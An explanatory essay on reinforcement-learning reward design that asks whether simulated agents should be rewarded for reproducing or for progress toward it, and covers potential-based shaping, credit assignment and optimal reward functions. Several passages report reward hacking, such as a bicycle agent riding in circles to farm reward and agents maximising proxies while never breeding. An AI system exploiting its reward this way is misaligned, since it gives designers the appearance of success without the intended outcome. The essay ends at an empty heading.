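# Reward as a proxy for fitness: should a learning agent be rewarded for reproducing or for making progress towards it?

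## What is the choice between rewarding reproduction and rewarding progress?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody shows it the right actions. Its designer decides only what to reward, and that decision determines much of what the agent ends up doing.

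Suppose a designer wants agents to reproduce, as in a simulation of evolving creatures. The designer could use a birth reward, which an agent receives only when it reproduces. This reward matches the aim exactly, but the agent hardly ever receives it. Alternatively, the designer could use a progress reward, which the agent receives for intermediate steps that usually lead to reproduction, such as finding food or storing energy. Agents find food far more often than they reproduce, so they can start learning from this reward almost at once. But food is then a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the one that matters, and an agent can become very good at feeding itself without ever reproducing.

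### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position and remaining energy. It picks an action, enters a new state, and receives a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the size of that reward.

The agent's target is the whole stream of rewards and not just the next one. A stream without end could add up to infinity, so the usual practice is to shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay. This is the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number a little below 1. If r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step from now, and so on, the agent tries to maximise the discounted return:

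G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

To act on such a sum, the agent needs a forecast of it. The value function is the agent's learned estimate, for each state, of the discounted reward still to come. A simple learner corrects this estimate after every step. It moves the value of the state it has just left, V(s), part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the value of the state it has entered, V(s′):

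V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Rewards come from outside the agent, which cannot change the rule that sets them. Values are the agent's own estimates, and they improve with experience. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because it leads to one that does.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares reinforcement learning with animal learning. Rewards correspond to what psychologists call primary rewards, which evolution has built in because they mattered for reproduction. Values correspond to secondary rewards, which an animal acquires during its lifetime by learning that one thing predicts another. The paper also points out that the theory of reinforcement learning works the same way whatever the source of the rewards. The same mathematics covers an animal that eats to end its hunger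 and one that craves an addictive drug. The theory therefore leaves open which reward function an agent should have.

### Whole lives and single steps

A learning agent receives reward step by step, but reproductive success is a property of its whole life. An external fitness function takes the agent's entire history of interaction with its world and returns one number, such as its count of offspring.

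Two processes then run at different speeds. Within a life, the agent learns from its reward function. Across lives, selection acts on each agent's total fitness or score over its life, so it doesn't correct individual mistakes. Lineages with high fitness leave more descendants or, in a simulation, the designer's program copies the agents that scored well and drops the rest. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe these processes as two nested searches. The outer search looks for a good reward function and can pick up what holds in every environment the lineage meets, such as the value of food. The inner search builds a value function and picks up what is particular to the current environment, such as where the food is.

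The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* applies the same picture to companies as well as organisms. The outer loop is slow and needs an enormous number of trials, but it relies on ground truth, such as whether a firm goes bankrupt or an animal leaves descendants. The inner loop learns from far fewer trials but may learn the wrong thing. One of the essay's examples is a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, in which Max Jaderberg and his colleagues trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from a reward, the points it earned during a match. Fitness was measured by winning, and between matches, selection replaced the weaker agents with mutated versions of the better ones, which also adjusted the agents' internal rewards.

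A designer can also make the two scores agree by using the fitness-based reward, which is the reward function whose total over a life equals the fitness score. Singh and colleagues note that if fitness is the number of children, this function can give one unit of reward for each birth and zero otherwise. Such a reward may not produce the most births, because a particular learner may reach higher fitness with a quite different reward, called its optimal reward function.

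Even when the reward matches fitness perfectly, the agent discounts future rewards, which the fitness score doesn't do. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, fitness was the total amount of food an agent ate in its life, without discounting, while the learner used a discount factor γ of 0.99. If fitness counts births instead, a birth at step 9,000 counts as much as one at step 40, but a young agent with that discount factor gives the later birth practically no weight. An agent rewarded for births therefore favors early ones, which is close to maximizing fitness but not identical to it.

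### A forager and three ways to reward it

An imaginary forager, for example, finds an item of food every ten steps once it has learned its way around. Each item adds one unit to its energy store, which holds at most four. It can keep eating when the store is full, but the extra energy is lost. It can also choose to breed when the store is full, which uses all four units. If it breeds as soon as it can, it has one offspring every 40 steps.

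Its designer could choose any of these reward functions:

- a birth reward of 1 for each offspring;
- a food reward of 1 for each item eaten;
- a store reward, paid at every step and equal to the units of energy then in store.

The birth reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. Even a skilled forager gets no reward on 39 steps out of 40.

Rewarding only births does no harm to a forager that already knows its world. With γ = 0.99 and a birth every 40 steps, the discounted value of all future births is γ⁴⁰ + γ⁸⁰ + γ¹²⁰ + …, or 2.02, just after a birth. It rises to 2.23 after the first item of food, 2.47 after the second and 2.73 after the third. These items earn no reward, but each raises the value because it brings the next birth ten steps closer. An accurate value function therefore turns a birth reward into a graded measure of progress, which gives the forager good reason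 to eat. But a novice can't yet rely on these values, because it has to learn them from births and hasn't had any.

### Why births alone are hard to learn from

Suppose a novice acts at random, must make 20 two-way choices correctly in a row to fill its store, five for each item of food, and always breeds when the store is full. The chance of getting all 20 right by luck is 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so the first birth takes about a million attempts on average. Until then, every attempt earns zero reward, whether it fails at the first choice or the last.

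If the forager is instead rewarded for each item of food, it needs only five right choices in a row to earn a reward, which happens about once in 32 attempts. If it remembers what worked and continues from there, finding all four items takes about 128 attempts. Food is easier to find in most environments, since many routes usually lead to it, and most learners explore more cleverly than by tossing coins. Even so, the attempts needed for each stage add up when food is rewarded, rather than multiplying as they do when only births are.

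Delay makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.99, a birth 40 steps away is worth 0.67 now. A clumsy forager may need 200 steps, which reduces the value to 0.13. At 500 steps it is 0.007, and a small error in the estimate of anything nearer will outweigh it. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the value at 500 steps to 0.61, but the agent must then forecast over thousands of steps and all the chance events in them.

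The forager may also die before it reproduces. With a 1 in 200 chance of dying at each step, 82 foragers in 100 survive 40 steps, but only 8 in 100 survive 500. A novice that needs 500 steps to reproduce for the first time will therefore most likely die before it receives any reward to learn from.

When a birth does arrive, the learner must also work out which earlier act led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats delay, sparsity and breadth as separate obstacles to solving it. A delayed reward comes so long after the action behind it that the action's influence looks faint. Sparse rewards give the learner few outcomes to connect to its actions. Breadth is the number of different pathways that lead to the same result. If a dozen routes through the forager's world all end in a full store,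 a birth is weak evidence for any particular turn.

Under the learning rule given earlier, credit can travel slowly. Suppose the forager passes through 40 different states between one birth and the next, and all its values start at zero. The first birth raises only the value of the state just before it. In the next cycle, the state before that one gains a little value, and so on backwards, so the first state in the cycle gets no credit until the 40th birth. With a food reward, no state is more than ten steps from a reward, and ten cycles are enough for credit to reach every state. Better algorithms need fewer cycles because they spread credit over many steps at once, but they still need a rule for dividing it.

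Some learners hardly try to work out which of their actions led to a reward. *Evolution as Backstop* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a program that taught itself the video game Pong. In his illustration, it plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins 12. It then makes all 2,400 moves from the games it won more likely, and all 17,600 moves from the games it lost less likely, so a good return early in a lost game is treated as a mistake. Over thousands of games these errors average out, because good returns occur more often in games the program wins. After three nights of training, it played slightly better than the game's own computer opponent. The essay's harder case is a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which gives it one bit of information for judging millions or billions of decisions. A forager rewarded for giving birth is somewhere between the two,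 but unlike the Pong program, it may not get thousands of attempts over which its errors can average out.

A learner needs far fewer attempts when it knows how its world works. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites PILCO, a method that builds a model of its environment and uses it to trace the final reward back to the choices that led to it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods without a model can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to handle problems much more complex than the pole. As in the forager example, a birth reward is hard to learn from because of what the learner doesn't yet know, so a designer who can supply that knowledge in another way has less need for a progress reward.

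In general, though, the problem is still open. *SpikeCredit* (2026) calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge, particularly in tasks with long horizons, because many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome, and a learner can't easily tell useful behaviour from coincidence. The outcome also carries little information about timing. An agent that has kept no trace of what it did along the way can't recover that information from the birth.

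Births are a noisy reward as well as a rare one. *Individual stochasticity in the life history strategies of animals and plants* calculates how much lifetime offspring counts vary through luck alone. For animals, the median variance is 4.92 times the square of the mean, so the standard deviation is more than twice the mean. Many individuals leave few offspring or none, and a few leave a great many. At that level of variance, a designer has to watch about 500 lives to estimate a strategy's average number of births to within ten per cent (one standard error). An individual may behave well and still leave no offspring, and an agent that learns from births alone has only its own life from which to tell good behaviour from luck.

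### The opposite worry

These are all reasons to reward the forager for food, but an easier signal may teach the wrong thing. The figure of 128 attempts was based on the assumption that a forager with a full store breeds. The food reward gives it no reason to breed, because it collects one item every ten steps either way. The store reward is worse, because a forager that breeds promptly has about 1.5 units in store on average, while one that never breeds fills up and stays at 4. The better the agent learns to maximise this reward, the more surely it stops having offspring. *Evolution as Backstop* describes a similar risk for the capture-the-flag players, where an agent could pile up points for itself while neglecting its team and losing the match. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Some progress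 rewards avoid this problem by design, notably potential-based shaping, which adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a score for each state and leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

### What counts as fitness

A birth reward avoids this worry only if births are the designer's actual goal, and biologists do not agree that fitness means births. In *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?*, Alif, Dunning and colleagues (2022) measure long-term fitness by an individual's reproductive value, which is the number of copies of its gene variants that it can expect to pass on to distant generations. Calculating this requires a family tree many generations deep, which field biologists rarely have, so they count offspring instead and have to decide when to count. The study's options are eggs, hatchlings, fledglings and recruits (young that survive to join the adult population).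 A bird that lays ten eggs and loses every chick scores ten if biologists count eggs but zero if they count recruits.

There are many measures to choose from, even for a single species. *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations, reproductive value, and short‐term metrics*, a study of wild song sparrows, extracted six lifetime measures for each bird, including its lifespan and how many of its young were alive six days after hatching, and tested how well such measures predict longer-term genetic contributions. For humans, *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* starts from lifetime reproductive success, the total number of offspring an individual produces. This is one of the most widely used measures of fitness, in part because it requires following only one generation. The paper calls it a proxy and notes that researchers know little about how well it predicts genetic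 contributions beyond the first few generations.

A lifetime total also ignores when the births happen. *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep, describes an alternative called the individual growth rate, which is how fast a population would grow if every member were like the individual being measured. Suppose two foragers reproduce without mates, and one has two offspring in its first season while the other has two in its second. Their lifetime totals are equal, but a population that bred like the early forager would double every season, while one that bred like the late forager would take two seasons to double, a growth factor of 1.41 per season. Early births are worth more in a growing population, so discounting moves the agent in the right direction here, although it looked like a defect of the learner when fitness was a plain count.

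For the forager, fitness is the number of births in a life, all weighted equally. Its young can die like any other forager, but assume that nothing a parent does changes their chances. The expected number of survivors is then a fixed share of the births, so it matters little which of the two the designer counts. In a richer simulation, where offspring starve unless a parent feeds them, even a reward of 1 at each birth is a proxy for fitness. An agent could collect that reward in full by breeding as fast as possible and abandoning all its young.

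## Can progress be rewarded without changing which behaviour is best?

The food reward and the store reward both teach the forager to eat, but neither gives it a reason to breed. A designer can fix this by giving the agent a bonus for progress and taking the bonus back when the agent loses that progress or uses it up. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus of this kind never changes which behaviour is best. A 1998 experiment shows what can happen when the designer gives a bonus for progress and never takes it back.

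### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

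Klassen's (2016) lecture on the 1999 proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an agent moving along a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can earn more than 100 by doing this long enough. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball, since touching the ball repeatedly can earn more than scoring.

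The fix in Klassen's example is a penalty of 3 for every step back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Paying for changes in potential

The general method gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

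F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The designer may choose any bounded score. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a behaviour is best with the reward F added if and only if it is best without F.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a life passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

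The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every behaviour by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Klassen notes that this also preserves near-optimal behaviour, since a strategy slightly worse than the best remains worse by the same margin.

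An agent can still earn shaping reward on single steps around a loop, but the proof shows that it can't raise its total return by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all.

The theorem also has an "only if" half, which applies when the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what it rewards. Any bonus that depends only on the agent's transitions and does not have the form of F will then change the best behaviour in some environment, unless it amounts to a harmless change such as doubling every reward. Such a bonus can still do little damage in a particular environment. If the forager bred automatically whenever its store was full, for example, the fastest feeder would also be the fastest breeder, so a plain food reward would do little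 damage. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best behaviour in a given task.

A designer without such knowledge has reason to be careful even with modest bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given once, for reaching a milestone, can't accumulate but may still make the agent prefer a different route. Bonuses that recur at every step are worse in tasks that end, because they can give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

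### The forager with a potential

For the forager, a natural potential is its stored energy divided by 4, which is 0 when the store is empty and 1 when it is full. With γ = 0.99 and a birth reward of 1, the forager receives the following rewards.

| What the forager does | Birth reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, going from 0 units to 1 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 | 0.2475 |
| Eats, going from 1 unit to 2 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.245 |
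| Eats, going from 3 units to 4 | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Waits one step with a full store | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 | −0.01 |
| Breeds, emptying a full store | 1 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 | 0 |

A novice now gets a reward for its first item of food, after five right choices instead of twenty. If its energy later drops from two units to one, the penalty is 0.2525, slightly more than the reward for gaining that unit, so it can't increase its total reward by wasting energy and eating again.

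The entry for birth is odd because its reward is zero. The forager has already received the reward for breeding in four parts, one with each item of food. It still has a reason to breed, because with a full store it gets no more reward for food and loses 0.01 per step. Breeding empties the store, so the forager can be rewarded for filling it again.

The totals confirm this. A forager that starts empty and breeds promptly has a discounted return of 2.02, the same as with the birth reward alone. One that fills its store and never breeds collects four instalments and then loses 0.01 at every step. Discounted to the moment the store filled, these losses total 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which is the potential of a full store. They cancel the instalments, so the forager's return is 0, again the same as with the birth reward alone.

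### The ideal potential is expected reproduction

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The best choice is the value function of the birth reward under the best behaviour, meaning the discounted births an agent can still expect from each state. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), every optimal action then earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Where chance plays a part, this holds on average. The agent can therefore tell a good action from a bad one after a single step, without looking further ahead.

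Stored energy comes close to this ideal. As the prompt breeder fills its store, its value rises above the empty-store level by 0.21, 0.45, 0.71 and 1. The corresponding potentials are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Biologists have a similar quantity. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher defined the reproductive value of an individual as the number of offspring it can still expect, with later offspring discounted by the growth of the population in the meantime. If the population multiplies by λ each season, an individual of age x has the reproductive value

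v(x) = Σ λ⁻ᵏ × p(x, k) × m(x + k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here p(x, k) is the chance that it survives another k seasons, and m(x + k) is the average number of offspring at that age. If an agent's state is just its age and it is rewarded for each birth, its value function is the same sum with γᵏ in place of λ⁻ᵏ. The two sums are equal when γ = 1/λ, so a discount factor of 0.99 suits a population that grows by about one per cent per step.

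Fisher's formula uses the survival and births typical of each age, however individuals of that age behave. The ideal potential has a value for every state, so it distinguishes a well-fed forager from a starving one of the same age, and it assumes the best behaviour from then on. If reproductive value is defined in this second way, the ideal progress reward rewards an agent for each increase in its reproductive value. Growing, feeding and surviving a dangerous season are rewarded to the extent that they raise the number of births still to come, and an injury is penalised to the extent that it lowers that number.

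In Singh and colleagues' terms, an ideal potential would put into the primary reward what an animal otherwise has to learn. But a designer would need the true value function to build it, and anyone who knew that function would already have solved the problem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) makes this point about training a system to write mathematical proofs. It uses the value-function potential only as a model of a good step-by-step reward, and claims no guarantee from it.

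In practice, designers estimate the potential. Klassen's lecture describes how Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a grid in which every move gives a reward of -1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves still needed, and used minus that number as the potential. They also tried half that potential, as a deliberately poor estimate.

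The estimate can also improve during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from an AI model that interprets images and text, and keeps refining that potential. The paper relies on a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, which shows that the cancellation still works if the agent scores each state with the potential in force when the agent visited it. Many learners store old experiences and reuse them, and Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee fails if a program updates the potential of the later state in a stored step but not that of the earlier one. Bahrpeyma also warns that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the theorem no longer applies to the original problem alone, because what the agent earns in a state then depends on what it has learned so far.

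### When the forager dies

The proof let T grow without limit, but a forager dies after a finite number of steps, T. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) therefore doesn't vanish, and it depends on the agent's final state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Marek Grześ (2017) with the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode (one full run of the task).

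For the forager, this means that its potential must be zero at death. Suppose it has a full store and one step to live, and that an attempt to breed uses up the store but succeeds nine times in ten. Trying to breed earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, and not trying earns 0 − 1 = −1, so it should try. If the designer forgets the rule and leaves the potential of a full store at 1 after death, not trying earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The forager then earns more by dying with a full store than by trying to breed, which means an average of 0.9 fewer births.

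*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that if the final potential is set to zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. A forager that starved after finding three items has the same discounted total as one that found none, just as it would with the birth reward alone. Shaping therefore helps only learners that use the rewards along the way, not methods that compare only whole-life totals. The paper does not set the final potential to zero, giving up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same in order to speed up learning.

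The rule can also encourage early deaths. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a strip of lava that ended the episode. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, so it was negative everywhere and rose to zero when an agent died. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earned a reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Lava was never the best choice over a whole episode, but an inexperienced agent had not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps of training, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava with shaping, compared with 23 per cent without it. The forager's potential is never negative, so its shaping reward for dying is never positive.

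### A head start that fades

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does to a simple learner. Many learners keep a table with an estimate for each action in each state, called a Q-value and written Q(s, a). One learner receives the shaping reward. A second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After the same experience, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

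r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the new state. The second learner has no shaping terms in its reward, but its two estimates are larger by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so its correction comes out the same. Given the same experiences, the tables always differ by exactly Φ. Most learners choose between actions by comparing their estimates within one state, where adding the same Φ to all of them makes no difference, so the two also behave alike.

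Shaping therefore gives such a learner only a set of first guesses, and each correction replaces part of a guess with experience. If the learner moves an estimate one tenth of the way each time, the starting value has a direct weight of only 12 per cent after 20 corrections. A wrong potential can thus be harmless in the end, but it can also slow learning down, since the learner has to correct it first. Wiewiora warns that initial values below the true ones can make the time to reach a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The forager's potential has nearly the right shape, but as a first guess it is about two births too low in every state.

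Müller and Kudenko found that a learner's starting estimates matter even with an ideal potential. They tested a learner on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value function as the potential. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, but when they started at 0, it found one quickly. To fix this, they add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which adjusts the rewards to the starting estimates without changing how the states rank.

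They also point out that, because γ is below 1, a small enough increase in potential earns a negative reward. A forager with three units in store that grazes 0.02 of a unit per step is making progress, yet it loses about 0.0026 each step. It would lose 0.0075 by standing still, so grazing is still the better choice, but a learner that has tried only grazing sees a penalty. The size of the potential matters too. If the designer scored the full store at 2 instead of 1, a birth would bring a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, and breeding would at first look like a mistake to a novice.

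Wiewiora's result applies to learners that store their estimates in a table. Most current systems use neural networks, in which correcting one estimate changes others, and Bahrpeyma advises against assuming that the equivalence holds for them. Müller and Kudenko say the equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training.

### Bonuses that depend on what the agent does

Some useful bonuses don't fit the potential form. A novelty bonus, for example, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it depends on everything the agent has seen before. Earlier methods kept such bonuses from changing which behaviour is best by subtracting each one later in the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards,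 where an episode can last 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a subtraction delayed until the end of such an episode is about 10¹⁹ times the original bonus. Agents trained with this delayed subtraction stopped exploring almost at once and stood still.

Their own method estimates the value of the game's reward and the bonus separately. If an action looks worse than the agent's current behaviour by the game's reward alone, the method lowers the bonus enough that the action still looks worse with the bonus included. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises the bonus enough to keep it that way. It leaves the bonus unchanged when no correction is needed. Unlike in potential-based shaping, the total bonus can depend on what the agent does, but the best behaviour stays the same.

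The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that never settles on a strategy that changing a single action would clearly improve. The evidence so far comes from one game, with 20 runs for most methods. The best version of the new method beat the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038), which none of the earlier optimum-preserving methods did. That version phased in the correction because value estimates are poor early in training. A forager rewarded for births would have the same problem more severely. Until it has bred, it has no evidence from which to estimate how many births an action will lead to, so the correction would be unreliable.

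### What the guarantee leaves open

All these results guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same, but not that an agent will find it. Bahrpeyma calls this the difference between safety and benefit. Of the work the review cites, a 2003 analysis by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong gives the most direct theoretical account of the benefit. They describe shaping as a way to reduce the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward.

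Khabibullaev and Dandekar used 160 training runs on two small grid tasks to measure how much this matters. Their agents could see only the squares around them, and the task itself rewarded them only at the goal. Like the agent on the bicycle, the agents in 20 of the runs also got a bonus for every move that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The agents learned the task in none of these runs. When the bonus used the same distances in the potential form, they learned it in 17 of 20 runs.

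On the lava task, agents learned faster than without shaping when the potential used shortest-path distances that took the lava into account, while a cruder potential based on straight-line distances made no clear difference. But on the other task, with the agents' view reduced to five squares by five, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, although all 10 runs without shaping succeeded. The researchers suspected the small reward their negative potential gave for standing still. But when they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown. With ten runs per condition these rates are rough, but they show that a correctly shaped reward can leave a limited learner worse off than no shaping.

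If a forager lives for only 500 steps, its behaviour while learning may matter more than the behaviour it would reach after a million. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it preserves the birth reward's ranking of behaviours. A forager with so little time to learn could have more offspring under a reward designed to change which behaviour is best.

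## Can an agent reach higher fitness when it is rewarded for something else?

By a rough calculation, the birth reward gives the forager more offspring than the food reward only if it lives for more than about 52 million steps. Suppose that each attempt takes ten steps and that the forager learns from a single success. Suppose also that when its store is full and it has no reason to breed, it still breeds by accident on one step in ten. With the food reward, it needs about 128 attempts, or 1,280 steps, to learn how to fill its store. After that it has an offspring about every 50 steps, so a life of 10,000 steps produces about 174 births. With the birth reward, it would breed every 40 steps once it had learned how, but learning takes about a million attempts, and a life of 10,000 steps allows only a thousand.

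The reward that produces the most births therefore depends on the learner and how long it lives, as well as on what the designer wants.

### Choosing a reward by the fitness it produces

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh and colleagues built this dependence into a definition. The optimal reward function, written r*, is

r* = argmax E[F(h)] over all r in R

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the set of reward functions that the designer is willing to consider, and r is any one of them.
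- h is the history of one life, meaning everything the agent observes and does while it learns from r in an environment drawn at random from the family the designer cares about.
- F(h) is the fitness of that life.
- E is the average over the environments and over chance events within a life.
- argmax picks out the r for which this average is highest.

The notation has no symbol for the learner, but the learner affects the history h. If the designer changes the learner's discount factor or learning rule, the same reward leads to a different history, and a different reward may be best.

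The set R always includes the fitness-based reward, so r*, the best reward in the set, gives at least as much expected fitness. This follows from the definition of r*, so it doesn't show how often r* does strictly better, or by how much. The guarantee is also only about averages, and r* may do worse in a particular life or in an unusual environment. Finally, it applies only to the true optimum. A real search tries a limited number of candidates and estimates the fitness of each from a limited number of lives, so it may settle on a reward that scored well by chance.

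Singh and colleagues measured fitness by the number of meals. They counted a reward as fitness-based if it gives an amount c on steps when the agent has just eaten and a smaller amount d on all other steps. If the agent eats F times in a life of T steps, its total reward is cF + d(T − F), which equals dT + (c − d)F. Since T is fixed and c is greater than d, this total rises with F, so every such reward ranks whole lives in the same order as fitness.

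The choice of d still affects a learner, because its estimates start close to zero. If d is −0.01 and γ is 0.99, a future without food is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it tries the others. A reward with d = 0 gives a hungry agent no such incentive to explore. In these experiments, agents given that reward did far worse than agents given the best reward in the family, and the researchers suspected that the lack of this incentive was the reason.

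### A small penalty for thirst

The first experiment, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water is in another. Their positions stay fixed during each life of 75,000 steps but vary between lives. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

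Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. Each function assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, so none could reward the agent for being in a particular place. The agent kept a table of estimates for each action in each state, and the researchers used the learning rate and exploration rate that worked best for each reward function.

The best reward gave the agent 1.0 when it was fed but thirsty, 0.5 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty. The agent is hungry at most steps, so the gap of 0.04 between the last two values mattered most. This gap acts as a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked at this penalty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward fell within a narrow range of positive thirst penalties. Larger penalties kept the agent's thirst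 quenched for much longer but left it too little time to eat.

With a fitness-based reward, the agent has to learn that drinking makes a later meal possible, and credit for the meal must travel back along the whole route from the food to the water. The thirst penalty gives it an immediate reason to drink.

### Playing with empty boxes

The second experiment uses the same grid but puts the food in two boxes, each in a corner. The agent has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, while the box is half open, or the food escapes. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step, and it contains food again once it closes.

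Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and on whether each box was open, half open or closed. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it could not gain fitness until then.

The best reward for the second condition gave the agent 0.5 for a meal when both boxes were open and 0.3 when only one was. A hungry agent got −0.05 in most states but only −0.01 while a box was half open. This small difference made the agent open boxes long before they contained anything. By the time the food arrived, it had learned to reach and open the boxes, and its fitness rose at an almost steady rate from then on. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent only then began to learn that boxes lead to food, and its fitness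 rose slowly at first.

The two agents also behaved differently. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually takes less, so an agent eats more if it goes back and forth. The agent with the best reward did this, while the agent with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they often failed to eat after opening a box.

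In their longer 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues note that a potential-based shaping reward might not have worked here, because its influence fades as the agent learns. The agent could have stopped opening boxes before the food arrived.

### A forager that cannot see its food

The 2010 paper added a third experiment with a different kind of learner. Its world has nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors that join on the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

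This agent counts what has followed each of its actions, builds a model of the world from the counts, and plans with that model at every step. It assumes that its current observation is all it needs, which is false here because it has no record of which corridors it has already checked. The model therefore predicts food wherever the agent has eaten before. With the fitness-based reward, the agent relies on these predictions and gets stuck.

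The search could add only a bonus to the reward for eating. The bonus for each action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same place. It is close to 1 for an action the agent has not taken there for a long time and 0 for one it has just taken. In the best reward, the bonus had a weight of 0.989 and eating had a weight of 0.147.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps |
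|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1.09 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

With the best reward, the agent checks the corridors systematically and keeps doing so all its life. The agent still needs the reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat a worm only by accident.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

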